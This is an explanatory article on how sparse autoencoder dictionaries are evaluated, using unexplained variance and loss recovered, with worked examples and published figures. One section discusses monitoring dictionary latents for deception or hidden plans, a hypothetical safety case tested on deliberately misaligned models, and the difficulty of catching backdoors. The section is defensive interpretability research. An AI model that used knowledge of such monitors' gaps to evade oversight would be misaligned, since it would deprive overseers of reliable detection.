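# Unexplained variance and loss recovered as measures of how much of a model a sparse dictionary captures

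## What is a sparse dictionary, and what would it mean for one to cover a model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short sum of directions drawn from a long list. Researchers call this list, which is learned during training, a dictionary. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand neural networks by breaking them into parts that people can understand. Researchers hope that individual entries will stand for things people can name, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a piece of code.

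Dictionaries do not rebuild the model's internal state exactly, so their users need to know how much they leave out. Two common measures are the fraction of variance unexplained, which compares the rebuilt state with the original, and loss recovered, which measures how much of the model's skill at predicting text remains when the rebuilt state replaces the original. A high score can be misleading. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. It scored 98.2 per cent on a common form of loss recovered, but GPT-4 running on the rebuilt state predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

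### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token at each position. The intermediate numbers it computes are its activations, and at any given point in the network they form one vector per token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention layers move information between tokens and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) process each token separately. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it.

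Researchers can train a dictionary on the output of one layer or on the residual stream, and the choice affects the scores. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents more than 400 SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck between earlier and later layers. One layer's output is typically a small fraction of the stream, so a large error in that output is only a small error in what the rest of the network receives. A large error in the stream itself harms everything downstream.

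An activation vector is hard to interpret one number at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons. Each feature would have its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. These directions would overlap, but this would do little harm as long as few features were present at once. For example, a passage is rarely both in Korean and about HTTP requests. If the hypothesis holds, each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few feature directions, and the task is to find those directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* leaves open whether models really consist of features or features are only a convenient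 description after the fact.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An ordinary autoencoder squeezes a vector through a narrow middle layer and then restores it. An SAE has a middle layer much wider than its input, with almost every entry at zero on any given token. Two equations define it, and recent work such as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses them in this form:

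$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The encoder, on the first line, turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries into a vector $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ with $M$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of those $M$ entries to zero. The decoder, on the second line, multiplies each nonzero entry $f_i$ by its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds up the results. These directions are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and together they form the dictionary.

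Lieberum and colleagues call the learned entries latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model supposedly represents. Many earlier papers use "feature" for both. The distinction matters because showing that a dictionary covers a model partly means showing that its latents match features of the model.

Take a toy case with activation vectors of four numbers and a dictionary of ten directions. On some token seven latents are at zero and three are active, with strengths 5, 2 and 1. With the bias at zero, the decoder computes

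$$5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 2\,(0, 0, 1, 0) + 1\,(0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3,\ 4.6,\ 2,\ 0.8).$$

If the true activation was $(3.1, 4.5, 2.2, 0.5)$, the error vector (the original minus the reconstruction) is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.2, -0.3)$. Its squared length is 0.15, compared with 34.95 for the activation.

Training adjusts the weights to make two things small at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

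The reconstruction term is the squared error just computed. The sparsity term $S$ penalizes the use of latents, and the researcher sets the strength of the penalty with $\lambda$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the reconstruction term, the encoder could produce sparse labels that fail to preserve the activation, and without the sparsity term, it could use many small values on every example. Suppose $S$ counts active latents. Dropping the weakest latent from the toy example, and leaving the other two unchanged, raises the squared error from 0.15 to 0.55 and reduces the penalty by $\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above 0.4.

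SAE variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and rely on an L1 penalty, the sum of all the strengths, to push the others down. This penalty shrinks all strengths towards zero, including those of latents that belong in the sum, which Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest values on each token and zero the rest, which removes the need for a penalty. JumpReLU SAEs zero every value below a threshold that training sets separately for each latent. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models settle on a language, uses both of these newer designs, with JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma and TopK dictionaries for Qwen and Llama. In these dictionaries, a few hundred latents are active out of tens or hundreds of thousands.

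### Sparsity against fidelity

A dictionary's L0 is the average number of latents active per token. In the toy example, the token has 3 active latents. A lower L0 gives a person fewer latents to read on each token but leaves a larger error. There is no single right setting, so Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs of each size with different values of $\lambda$ and plotted each one's error against its L0. If two dictionaries have the same size and L0, the one with the smaller error is better.

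A reconstruction score means little without the L0, the average number of latents active on each input. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. For example, four independent directions can reconstruct any vector of four numbers, even if the directions don't represent anything meaningful.

A dictionary can also score well at low L0 without capturing any structure. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely wide dictionary that uses one latent per token. It has an entry for every possible activation vector, so it reconstructs perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it only relabels the activations. Real dictionaries are far from this limit, but a mild form of the same effect is present in any comparison of dictionary sizes. Adding latents loosens the bottleneck, and some of the fall in error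 comes from that alone.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. The larger dictionaries had fewer working latents than their nominal sizes suggest. About 65 per cent of the latents in the 34-million dictionary were dead, meaning that they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

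### Loss, and what a nat is

Damage to a model's activations shows up in its cross-entropy loss, the quantity that language-model training minimises. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The reported loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5 per cent, for the right token. A rise of 0.1 nats from any starting level cuts the typical probability of the right token by about a tenth.

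Bricken and colleagues illustrate the averaging with a network that has a single neuron, which either fires or does not. The data contain four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the network can predict the token there with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. Because the loss is lower in the second case, training on it can produce neurons that respond to multiple contexts even without superposition.

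### Three senses of "cover"

Someone who says a dictionary covers a model may mean that it rebuilds the model's activations, preserves its behaviour, or explains its computation.

The fraction of variance unexplained measures how far a dictionary's reconstructions are from the original activations. It is the squared error, scaled so that always predicting the average activation would score 1. It does not depend on what the model does with the vectors afterwards.

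To measure how well a dictionary preserves the model's behaviour, researchers splice it in by replacing the activation with its reconstruction, then run the later layers and record the rise in loss. This rise need not track the distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable fractions of unexplained variance for dictionaries on attention layers, MLP layers and the residual stream, but splicing consistently raised the loss more in the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because the residual stream acts as a bottleneck.

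Individual latents show a similar mismatch between size and effect. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off active latents one at a time to see which ones the answer "Sacramento" depended on. Only three of the ten most strongly active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers affected the answer but ranked 70th by activation. Squared error gives more weight to larger activations, so a dictionary could lose a latent like this one with little increase in unexplained variance and still damage the answer. This is one prompt, which Templeton and colleagues call somewhat cherry-picked, so it shows only that such a mismatch can occur.

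Explaining a model's computation requires more than accurate reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues list three conditions for a decomposition to be useful for interpreting a network: a person can describe when each latent is active, a person can describe its downstream effects in a way that fits the first description, and the latents together account for a significant portion of the layer's function, as measured by the loss. Unexplained variance and loss recovered bear only on the last condition. The infinitely wide dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly, so splicing it into the model changes nothing, and it scores perfectly on both metrics while explaining nothing. An explanation may also need to distinguish features that always occur together in the data, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further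 assumptions.

The metrics directly measure how well a dictionary rebuilds activations and preserves the model's behaviour, but a claim about the model's computation needs a separate argument. Bricken and colleagues made one for a latent that seemed to represent Arabic script. Text in Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens and 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. Because an SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them, Bricken and colleagues also had to rule out that latents merely reflect patterns in the text. They shuffled the trained model's weights and fitted a dictionary to the scrambled version. Many of its latents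 responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

This is decent evidence about one latent, which Bricken and colleagues chose because it was easy to check. They said it was an important open question how much of a model a whole dictionary's features explain, and that defining the metrics needed more work.

### Why coverage matters for safety

Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking, security flaws in code and biological weapons. They warned against reading much into this, since a model can represent lying without lying. Someone might also search the dictionary for signs of a harmful plan, find none, and conclude that the model has no such plan. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how much of the model the dictionary describes, because the plan could be in the part it leaves out.

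A dictionary can lack latents for concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues could find latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts are the most likely to lack a latent. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to include one dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically, showing that if activations are built from a fixed stock of sparse features, a growing dictionary approximately recovers the most prevalent ones first.

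A dictionary may still capture a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. But someone searching for a New York City latent would find nothing, and the safety argument depends on this kind of search. Unexplained variance and loss recovered would also give little warning. Both are averages over tokens, so a dictionary could lose something that matters once in a billion tokens with no visible change in either.

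Anthropic ran into this problem when it sketched how a developer might one day argue that a highly capable model is safe to deploy. The sketch is hypothetical and not company policy. The developer monitors latents linked to deception or malign plans and has to show that they would catch any concerning line of reasoning. The argument relies on trials in which one team builds deliberately misaligned models and another tries to catch them with the dictionary. It does not claim that SAE latents describe the model's computation correctly, which Anthropic considers hard to demonstrate. Anthropic still lists missing features among the limitations and calls the problem hard, especially for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through a small amount of training data.

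Coverage matters less to someone who already knows what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review large evaluations in which simple methods, such as a classifier trained directly on the activations, beat SAEs at detecting a concept named in advance. One reason they offer is that a reconstruction holds strictly less information than the original activations. They think the strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody thought to name, including in audits and safety work. Auditors who use a dictionary this way depend most on it being complete, because they have no list of concepts to check it against.

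## How is the fraction of variance unexplained computed?

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares a dictionary's squared error with the squared error of always guessing the average activation. A raw squared error is hard to interpret on its own because activations have no common scale. Lieberum and colleagues report that the norms (lengths) of Gemma 2's activation vectors can vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites. An error of 10 could be negligible at one layer and larger than the activation itself at another.

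### From squared error to a fraction

In the toy example of the previous section, the activation $(3.1, 4.5, 2.2, 0.5)$ had a squared error of 0.15. Suppose the mean activation over a large dataset is $\boldsymbol{\mu} = (2, 3, 1, 1)$. Guessing the mean for this token gives a squared error of

$$1.1^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.2^2 + (-0.5)^2 = 5.15,$$

so the dictionary leaves about 3 per cent of the error that the guess leaves. FVU makes this comparison over $N$ tokens, averaging each kind of error before dividing:

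$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\|_2^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\mathbf{x}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}\|_2^2}$$

The numerator is the mean squared error. The denominator is the total variance of the activations, which is the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), which applies dictionaries to a model that relates images to text, writes FVU in this form. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 means that the dictionary does no better than the constant guess. The score exceeds 1 when the dictionary does worse than that guess.

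"Normalised mean squared error" usually means FVU, though some people use the term when they divide the error by something other than the variance. "Fraction of variance explained" and "explained variance" usually mean $1 - \text{FVU}$, which is the $R^2$ of regression analysis with the variance summed over all the entries of a vector. This sum gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more.

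Some papers put the variance of the error in the numerator in place of its mean square. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does so, and so do Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, who give each latent a memory of earlier tokens. Both compute

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j)},$$

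where $j$ runs over the entries of the vector and each variance runs over tokens. Writing $\mathbf{e}$ for the error vector and $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$ for its average over tokens, the two numerators differ by a constant:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\mathbf{e}_i\|_2^2 = \sum_j \text{Var}(e_j) + \|\bar{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2.$$

A dictionary that missed every activation by the same nonzero vector would get a perfect explained variance but an imperfect $R^2$. The decoder's bias can cancel a constant offset, so the two scores should nearly agree on text like the training text. On other text, the average error may not be close to zero, and explained variance will then be higher than $R^2$.

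### What the papers divide by

The choice of denominator matters more. Lieberum and colleagues divide by the error of always predicting the dataset mean, as in the formula above. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same baseline for its dictionaries on Qwen3 models and reports one minus the result. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, also report "explained variance", but they define it as

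$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2}.$$

This divides by the raw squared norm, which is the error of always guessing zero. Averaged over tokens, the squared norm splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\mathbf{x}_i\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\mathbf{x}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}\|_2^2 + \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|_2^2.$$

The average squared norm of the activations is their variance plus the squared norm of their mean. The mean is the same on every token, so a dictionary can reproduce it with its bias alone. Suppose the average squared norm is 100, the squared norm of the mean is 50, and the dictionary's average squared error is 10. The variance is then 50. The norm-based score is $1 - 10/100$, or 90 per cent explained, and the variance-based score is $1 - 10/50$, or 80 per cent.

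In this example, a dictionary that output the mean on every token, with no latents active, would score 50 per cent on the norm-based measure and zero on the variance-based one. If the mean accounted for 90 of the 100 units, an error of 10 would still count as 90 per cent explained by norm, although the dictionary had explained none of the variance. In general, the norm-based unexplained share equals FVU multiplied by $1 - m$, where $m$ is the mean's share of the squared norm. The norm-based score is therefore never lower than the variance-based score on the same data, and converting between them requires $m$.

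Before training the dictionary, Gao and colleagues subtract the average of each activation vector's entries from every entry, then scale the result to length 1. They divide the dictionary's mean squared error on these rescaled vectors by the error of always predicting the mean of those vectors. Because every rescaled vector has the same length, a token with a huge activation counts no more than any other. The dictionary also doesn't have to reconstruct the original vector's length.

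Dividing every activation at a given site by the same constant, as Lieberum and colleagues do during training, does not change FVU because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Rescaling each vector separately does change FVU.

### Averages of ratios

Add a second token to the toy example, with a squared error of 0.60 and a squared distance from the mean of 0.85. FVU as defined above gives

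$$\frac{0.15 + 0.60}{5.15 + 0.85} = 12.5\%.$$

Dividing token by token and then averaging gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.15}{5.15} + \frac{0.60}{0.85}\right) \approx 36.8\%.$$

The first calculation gives the share of total variation that the dictionary misses, and tokens far from the mean dominate the result. The second gives each token equal weight, so a dictionary that does badly on many small activations gets a bad score.

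*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses an average of ratios but calls it FVU. It studies embeddings, the vectors a model outputs to represent a whole input, and divides the variance of each embedding's error by the variance of the embedding. Each variance is taken over the entries of a single vector, so the baseline is not the dataset mean either. Gao and colleagues' score is also close to an average of ratios, because scaling to unit length makes each token's error relative to the size of its activation. He and colleagues define explained variance for one activation, so the definition doesn't specify how they combined results across 50 million evaluation tokens.

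A spread of values is more informative than either average. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its metrics alongside the mean, which would show whether a group of tokens is badly reconstructed even when the average is good.

### What moves the score when the dictionary stays the same

A few tokens with very large norms can greatly lower FVU. Suppose a text has 1,024 tokens, of which 1,023 are ordinary, each with a squared distance from the mean of 1 and a squared error of 0.3. The remaining token, which marks the start of the text, has a squared distance of 10,000 and a squared error of 1. FVU is 30 per cent for the ordinary tokens alone. Including the marker lowers it to $307.9 / 11{,}023$, or 2.8 per cent, ignoring the small shift in the mean. This drop comes only from reproducing one vector that is nearly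 the same in every text.

So it matters which tokens researchers leave out. Lieberum et al. mask padding and the start and end markers when they compute FVU. He et al. and Luo et al. drop start-of-text activations from the training data. Chat models have a similar problem, because their format puts the same few tokens before every user message. Lieberum et al. left out these prefix tokens when they trained dictionaries on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, because their activations have much larger norms.

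*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how far the effect can go in real models. It splits FVU along the first principal component, the single direction in which activations vary most:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

Here $w_1$ is the share of the variance that lies along that direction, and "content" means everything else. Dictionaries trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33.0 per cent of the content variance unexplained, so the figure for total variance understated the content error by a factor of about 890. Almost none of the error lies along the first component, so this ratio implies that the component holds about 99.9 per cent of the variance. Dividing by the variance instead of the squared norm does not fix the problem, because subtracting the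 mean removes only what is constant, and the activations vary along this direction.

Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text. Lieberum and colleagues measured this for dictionaries with 131,000 latents at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with special tokens masked. The error was close to zero on the first tokens and rose rapidly over the next few. For attention layers it kept rising but was almost flat after 100 tokens. For MLP layers it peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. For the residual stream it rose throughout and levelled off more slowly. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention layers do more when there is a long context to draw on, while MLP layers mostly process local patterns. These curves show squared error before dividing by the variance at each position. Activations may vary less near the start of a text, where there is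 little context, so the fraction of variance unexplained on early tokens may be higher than their low squared error suggests.

An evaluation on short texts gives the early tokens more weight. Gao and colleagues used 64-token texts in all their experiments, so the first ten positions made up 16 per cent of each text. In the 1,024-token texts that Lieberum and colleagues used, those positions made up 1 per cent. If early tokens are easy to reconstruct in GPT-4 as well, the shorter texts make its dictionaries look somewhat better.

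Texts longer than those in training raise the error instead. He and colleagues trained on texts of at most 1,024 tokens, then ran their dictionaries on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens of each, the error was 12 per cent higher than on the training data, even though L0 had risen from 50 to 55. The long documents came from a different collection, so some of the increase may be due to their subject matter rather than their length.

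The source of the data affected the results when Lieberum and colleagues took dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and ran them on activations from responses written by the chat version. The dictionaries transferred less well when measured by FVU than by the rise in the model's loss. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training adds features that increase the reconstruction error but matter little for predicting the next token. They also compared kinds of text, using loss instead of FVU. The dictionaries did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, perhaps because their training text was mostly English.

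Even the rule for choosing active latents slightly affects explained variance. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, trained a TopK dictionary with exactly 64 active latents per token. When they kept the same weights but switched to a fixed threshold that let through 64 latents on average, explained variance fell from 85.77 to 85.11 per cent.

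Repeating the training seems to change FVU little. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured the FVU of eight training runs, using about a million activations drawn after training. At layer 3 all eight values were close to 0.113, and the highest was only 0.0003 above the lowest. At layer 4 they were close to 0.155, with a gap of 0.0016. If other dictionaries are as stable, a gap of several percentage points between two papers comes from a difference in set-up rather than chance variation between training runs.

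### Sparsity, width and easy ways to a low FVU

A low FVU reflects no structure in the activations when L0 is close to the number of dimensions or when the dictionary is infinitely wide, as the previous section described. Real dictionaries can move some way towards either limit, so interpreting an FVU requires knowing L0, the number of latents and the dimension of the activation.

A wider dictionary improves reconstruction even at a fixed L0, because it offers more choice about which directions to use. Picking one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, and picking one out of 65,536 takes 16. With 64 active latents, the wider dictionary can therefore encode up to 128 more bits about each activation at the same L0.

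Comparing dictionaries on explained variance alone can also miss an improvement in sparsity. He et al. found that TopK dictionaries matched or beat ReLU dictionaries on explained variance while using about 50 active latents per token instead of about 150. The two designs look roughly equal on explained variance, but the TopK dictionary leaves a person about a third as many latents to interpret per token.

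L0 has to count every value the decoder uses, which is harder with newer designs. Luo and colleagues compared their dictionaries with Temporal Feature Analysis, a method that predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens and encodes only the remainder sparsely. On Pythia-160M, a small open model whose activations have 768 entries, the sparse part had an L0 of 20. But the decoder used about 2,660 nonzero values per token, more than three per activation entry, to explain 91.3 per cent of the variance. When Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to the 20 largest contributions, it explained 23.8 per cent.

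Their own design also has two counts of active latents. On Pythia-160M, about 22 latents become active per token, but each fades gradually over later tokens, so the decoder receives about 476 nonzero values, most of them small and left over from earlier tokens. Keeping only the 20 largest values lowered explained variance slightly, from 93.3 to 92.1 per cent. The same cut lowered it more on Gemma 2 2B, from 72.5 to 68.9 per cent.

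Principal component analysis, which finds the fixed set of directions that together explain the most variance, is a simple baseline that can show how much of a score comes from the number of active directions alone. At 64 active latents, the dictionaries in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reconstructed the content part better than 64 principal components did, even when the components could differ from token to token. This is evidence that the dictionaries' scores don't come only from the number of active directions. The dictionaries still left between 12 and 33 per cent of the content variance unexplained, depending on the model.

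More latents or a higher L0 do not always noticeably improve the score. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* found that doubling L0 from 80 to 160 had a limited effect on explained variance averaged over the layers of Qwen3 1.7B. At the attention output of layer 2, a dictionary with 65,000 latents had relatively low explained variance at both settings. The paper suggests that the extra latents there split features more finely and made training harder without improving reconstruction. FVU measures the dictionary that training found, which may be worse than the best possible dictionary of that size.

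### Published figures

The figures below come from two papers that define explained variance as one minus the ratio of the error's variance to the activations' variance. Luo and colleagues specify that they sum the variances over dimensions. BatchTopK is a form of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others.

| Dictionary | Model and layer | Latents | L0 | Variance explained | FVU |
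|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK (Balagansky and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 64 | 85.8% | 0.14 |
| BatchTopK (Luo and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 19.7 | 73% | 0.27 |
| Persistent SAE (Luo and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 22.6 newly active; about 560 read by the decoder | 73% | 0.27 |
| BatchTopK (Luo and colleagues) | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | 19.0 | 94% | 0.06 |
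| Persistent SAE (Luo and colleagues) | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | 22.3 newly active; about 476 read by the decoder | 93% | 0.07 |

The first two rows describe the same model at nominally the same layer, but their FVUs differ by a factor of nearly two, so neither FVU is a fixed property of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary with the lower FVU has four times as many latents and uses about three times as many per token. Balagansky and colleagues trained on a billion tokens of web text, while Luo and colleagues trained on about half a billion tokens from a more mixed collection. The table cannot show how much each of these differences contributes.

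The two BatchTopK dictionaries of Luo and colleagues have the same number of latents, almost the same L0 and the same training budget, but one explains 94 per cent of the variance in Pythia-160M and the other explains 73 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. Gemma's activations have 2,304 entries and Pythia's have 768, so the same 20 or so latents must reconstruct three times as many numbers. The dictionary is also 21 times as wide as Pythia's activations but only 7 times as wide as Gemma's. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in models built like GPT-4, where larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error with 32 active latents per token. A low FVU on a small model is therefore weak evidence that the same dictionary size and L0 would give a low FVU on a large one.

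## How is loss recovered computed, and why are the scores so high?

Loss recovered compares a language model's loss in three conditions: with its activations intact, with the activations at one site replaced by a dictionary's reconstructions, and with those activations wiped out. The score is 100 per cent if the reconstructions don't increase the loss, and 0 if they are no better than wiping out the activations. Wiping out the activations can increase the loss so much that a dictionary can seriously damage the model's performance and still score above 95 per cent.

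### Splicing step by step

Researchers first run the unmodified model on a body of text and average its loss over the tokens. They then run it again on the same text, but at the site where they trained the dictionary, they encode and decode each token's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and replace it with the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. In the residual stream, this replaces the earlier layers' combined output, while at an MLP or attention output it replaces only that layer's contribution. The later layers run on $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ with their original weights. The average loss of this second run is the spliced loss, and the delta loss is the spliced loss minus the original loss.

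Later attention layers move information between tokens, so reconstruction errors at one token can also affect the loss on later tokens. FVU doesn't measure this effect because it compares each vector only with its own reconstruction.

### The formula

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a design that separates the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strengths, so that the sparsity penalty no longer shrinks the strengths. To evaluate it, they took loss recovered from Bricken and colleagues. In the notation used here, their formula is

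$$R = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss under zero ablation, which sets the activation at the site to the zero vector on every token.

Suppose the original loss is 2 nats, the spliced loss is 3 and the zero-ablated loss is 13. Then

$$R = 1 - \frac{3 - 2}{13 - 2} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%.$$

The model's loss has nevertheless risen by a full nat, so its typical probability for the right token has fallen from $e^{-2}$, about 13.5 per cent, to $e^{-3}$, about 5 per cent. If zero ablation had given a loss of 4 instead of 13, the dictionary would have scored 50 per cent for the same increase in loss.

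Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, use the same quantity under the name "cross entropy loss score". They write it as

$$\frac{L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{zero}}}{L_{\text{orig}} - L_{\text{zero}}},$$

which gives $(3 - 13)/(2 - 13) = 10/11$ in the example. They give its range as 0 to 1, but the formula does not enforce either limit. A dictionary that hurts the model more than zeros do scores below 0, and one that happens to lower the loss scores above 1.

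Bricken and colleagues studied the MLP of a one-layer model. Zeroing that MLP's output leaves a model without an MLP, so the score is the share of the MLP's contribution that the dictionary preserves. But zeroing the residual stream in the middle of a large model removes everything the model has computed about the text so far, so the same formula compares the dictionary with having almost no model at all.

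### Why the baseline decides the score

Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the losses they used to compute their scores for Google's open model Gemma-7B, measured on more than a million tokens held out of training. The model's original loss was 2.543 nats. The table shows gated dictionaries with 131,072 latents and similar L0 at a middle layer and the last layer.

| Site | L0 | Zero-ablated loss | Spliced loss | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
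|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 31.8 | 30.359 | 2.648 | 0.106 | 99.6% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 36.0 | 2.588 | 2.553 | 0.011 | 76.4% |
| Attention output, layer 13 | 28.1 | 2.557 | 2.548 | 0.005 | 63.8% |
| Residual stream, layer 27 | 25.9 | 12.453 | 4.003 | 1.461 | 85.3% |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 27.3 | 26.111 | 3.375 | 0.832 | 96.5% |
| Attention output, layer 27 | 26.2 | 3.082 | 2.520 | −0.023 | 104.3% |

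At layer 13, the residual-stream dictionary has the best score but increases the model's loss the most, about 20 times as much as the attention dictionary. The attention dictionary has the worst score because that layer's attention output has little effect on the loss. Zeroing it raises the loss by only 0.014 nats, while zeroing the residual stream at the same layer raises it by almost 28.

Zeroing Gemma's residual stream at layer 13 gives a loss of 30 nats, which is much worse than guessing uniformly. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 256{,}000$, or about 12.45 nats. Zeroing the residual stream after the last layer produces this same loss, because nothing is left to favour one token over another. After zeroing at layer 13, the remaining layers still compute something from the blank input, and the model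 becomes confident in wrong tokens. A dictionary can therefore score highly against this baseline without preserving the model well. One with only 5.4 active latents per token scored 98.3 per cent at layer 13 while adding 0.47 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the right token by more than a third. The GPT-4 dictionary's score of 98.2 per cent was computed against a similar baseline.

The harshness of the baseline depends on the layer as well as on whether the site is an MLP, an attention layer or the residual stream. Zeroing the MLP output raises the loss by less than 0.25 nats at layers 6, 13 and 20 of Gemma-7B, but by more than 23 nats at layer 27. The layer 27 dictionary therefore scores 96.5 per cent, even though splicing it in more than halves the typical probability of the right token.

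Small denominators cause a different problem, because they turn small differences in loss into large differences in score. At the attention output of layer 13, one percentage point of loss recovered is 0.00014 nats. A gated dictionary with an L0 of 13.2 scored 76.6 per cent there, and one with an L0 of 28.1 scored 63.8 per cent, although a higher L0 would normally give a higher score. The two spliced losses differ by only 0.0018 nats.

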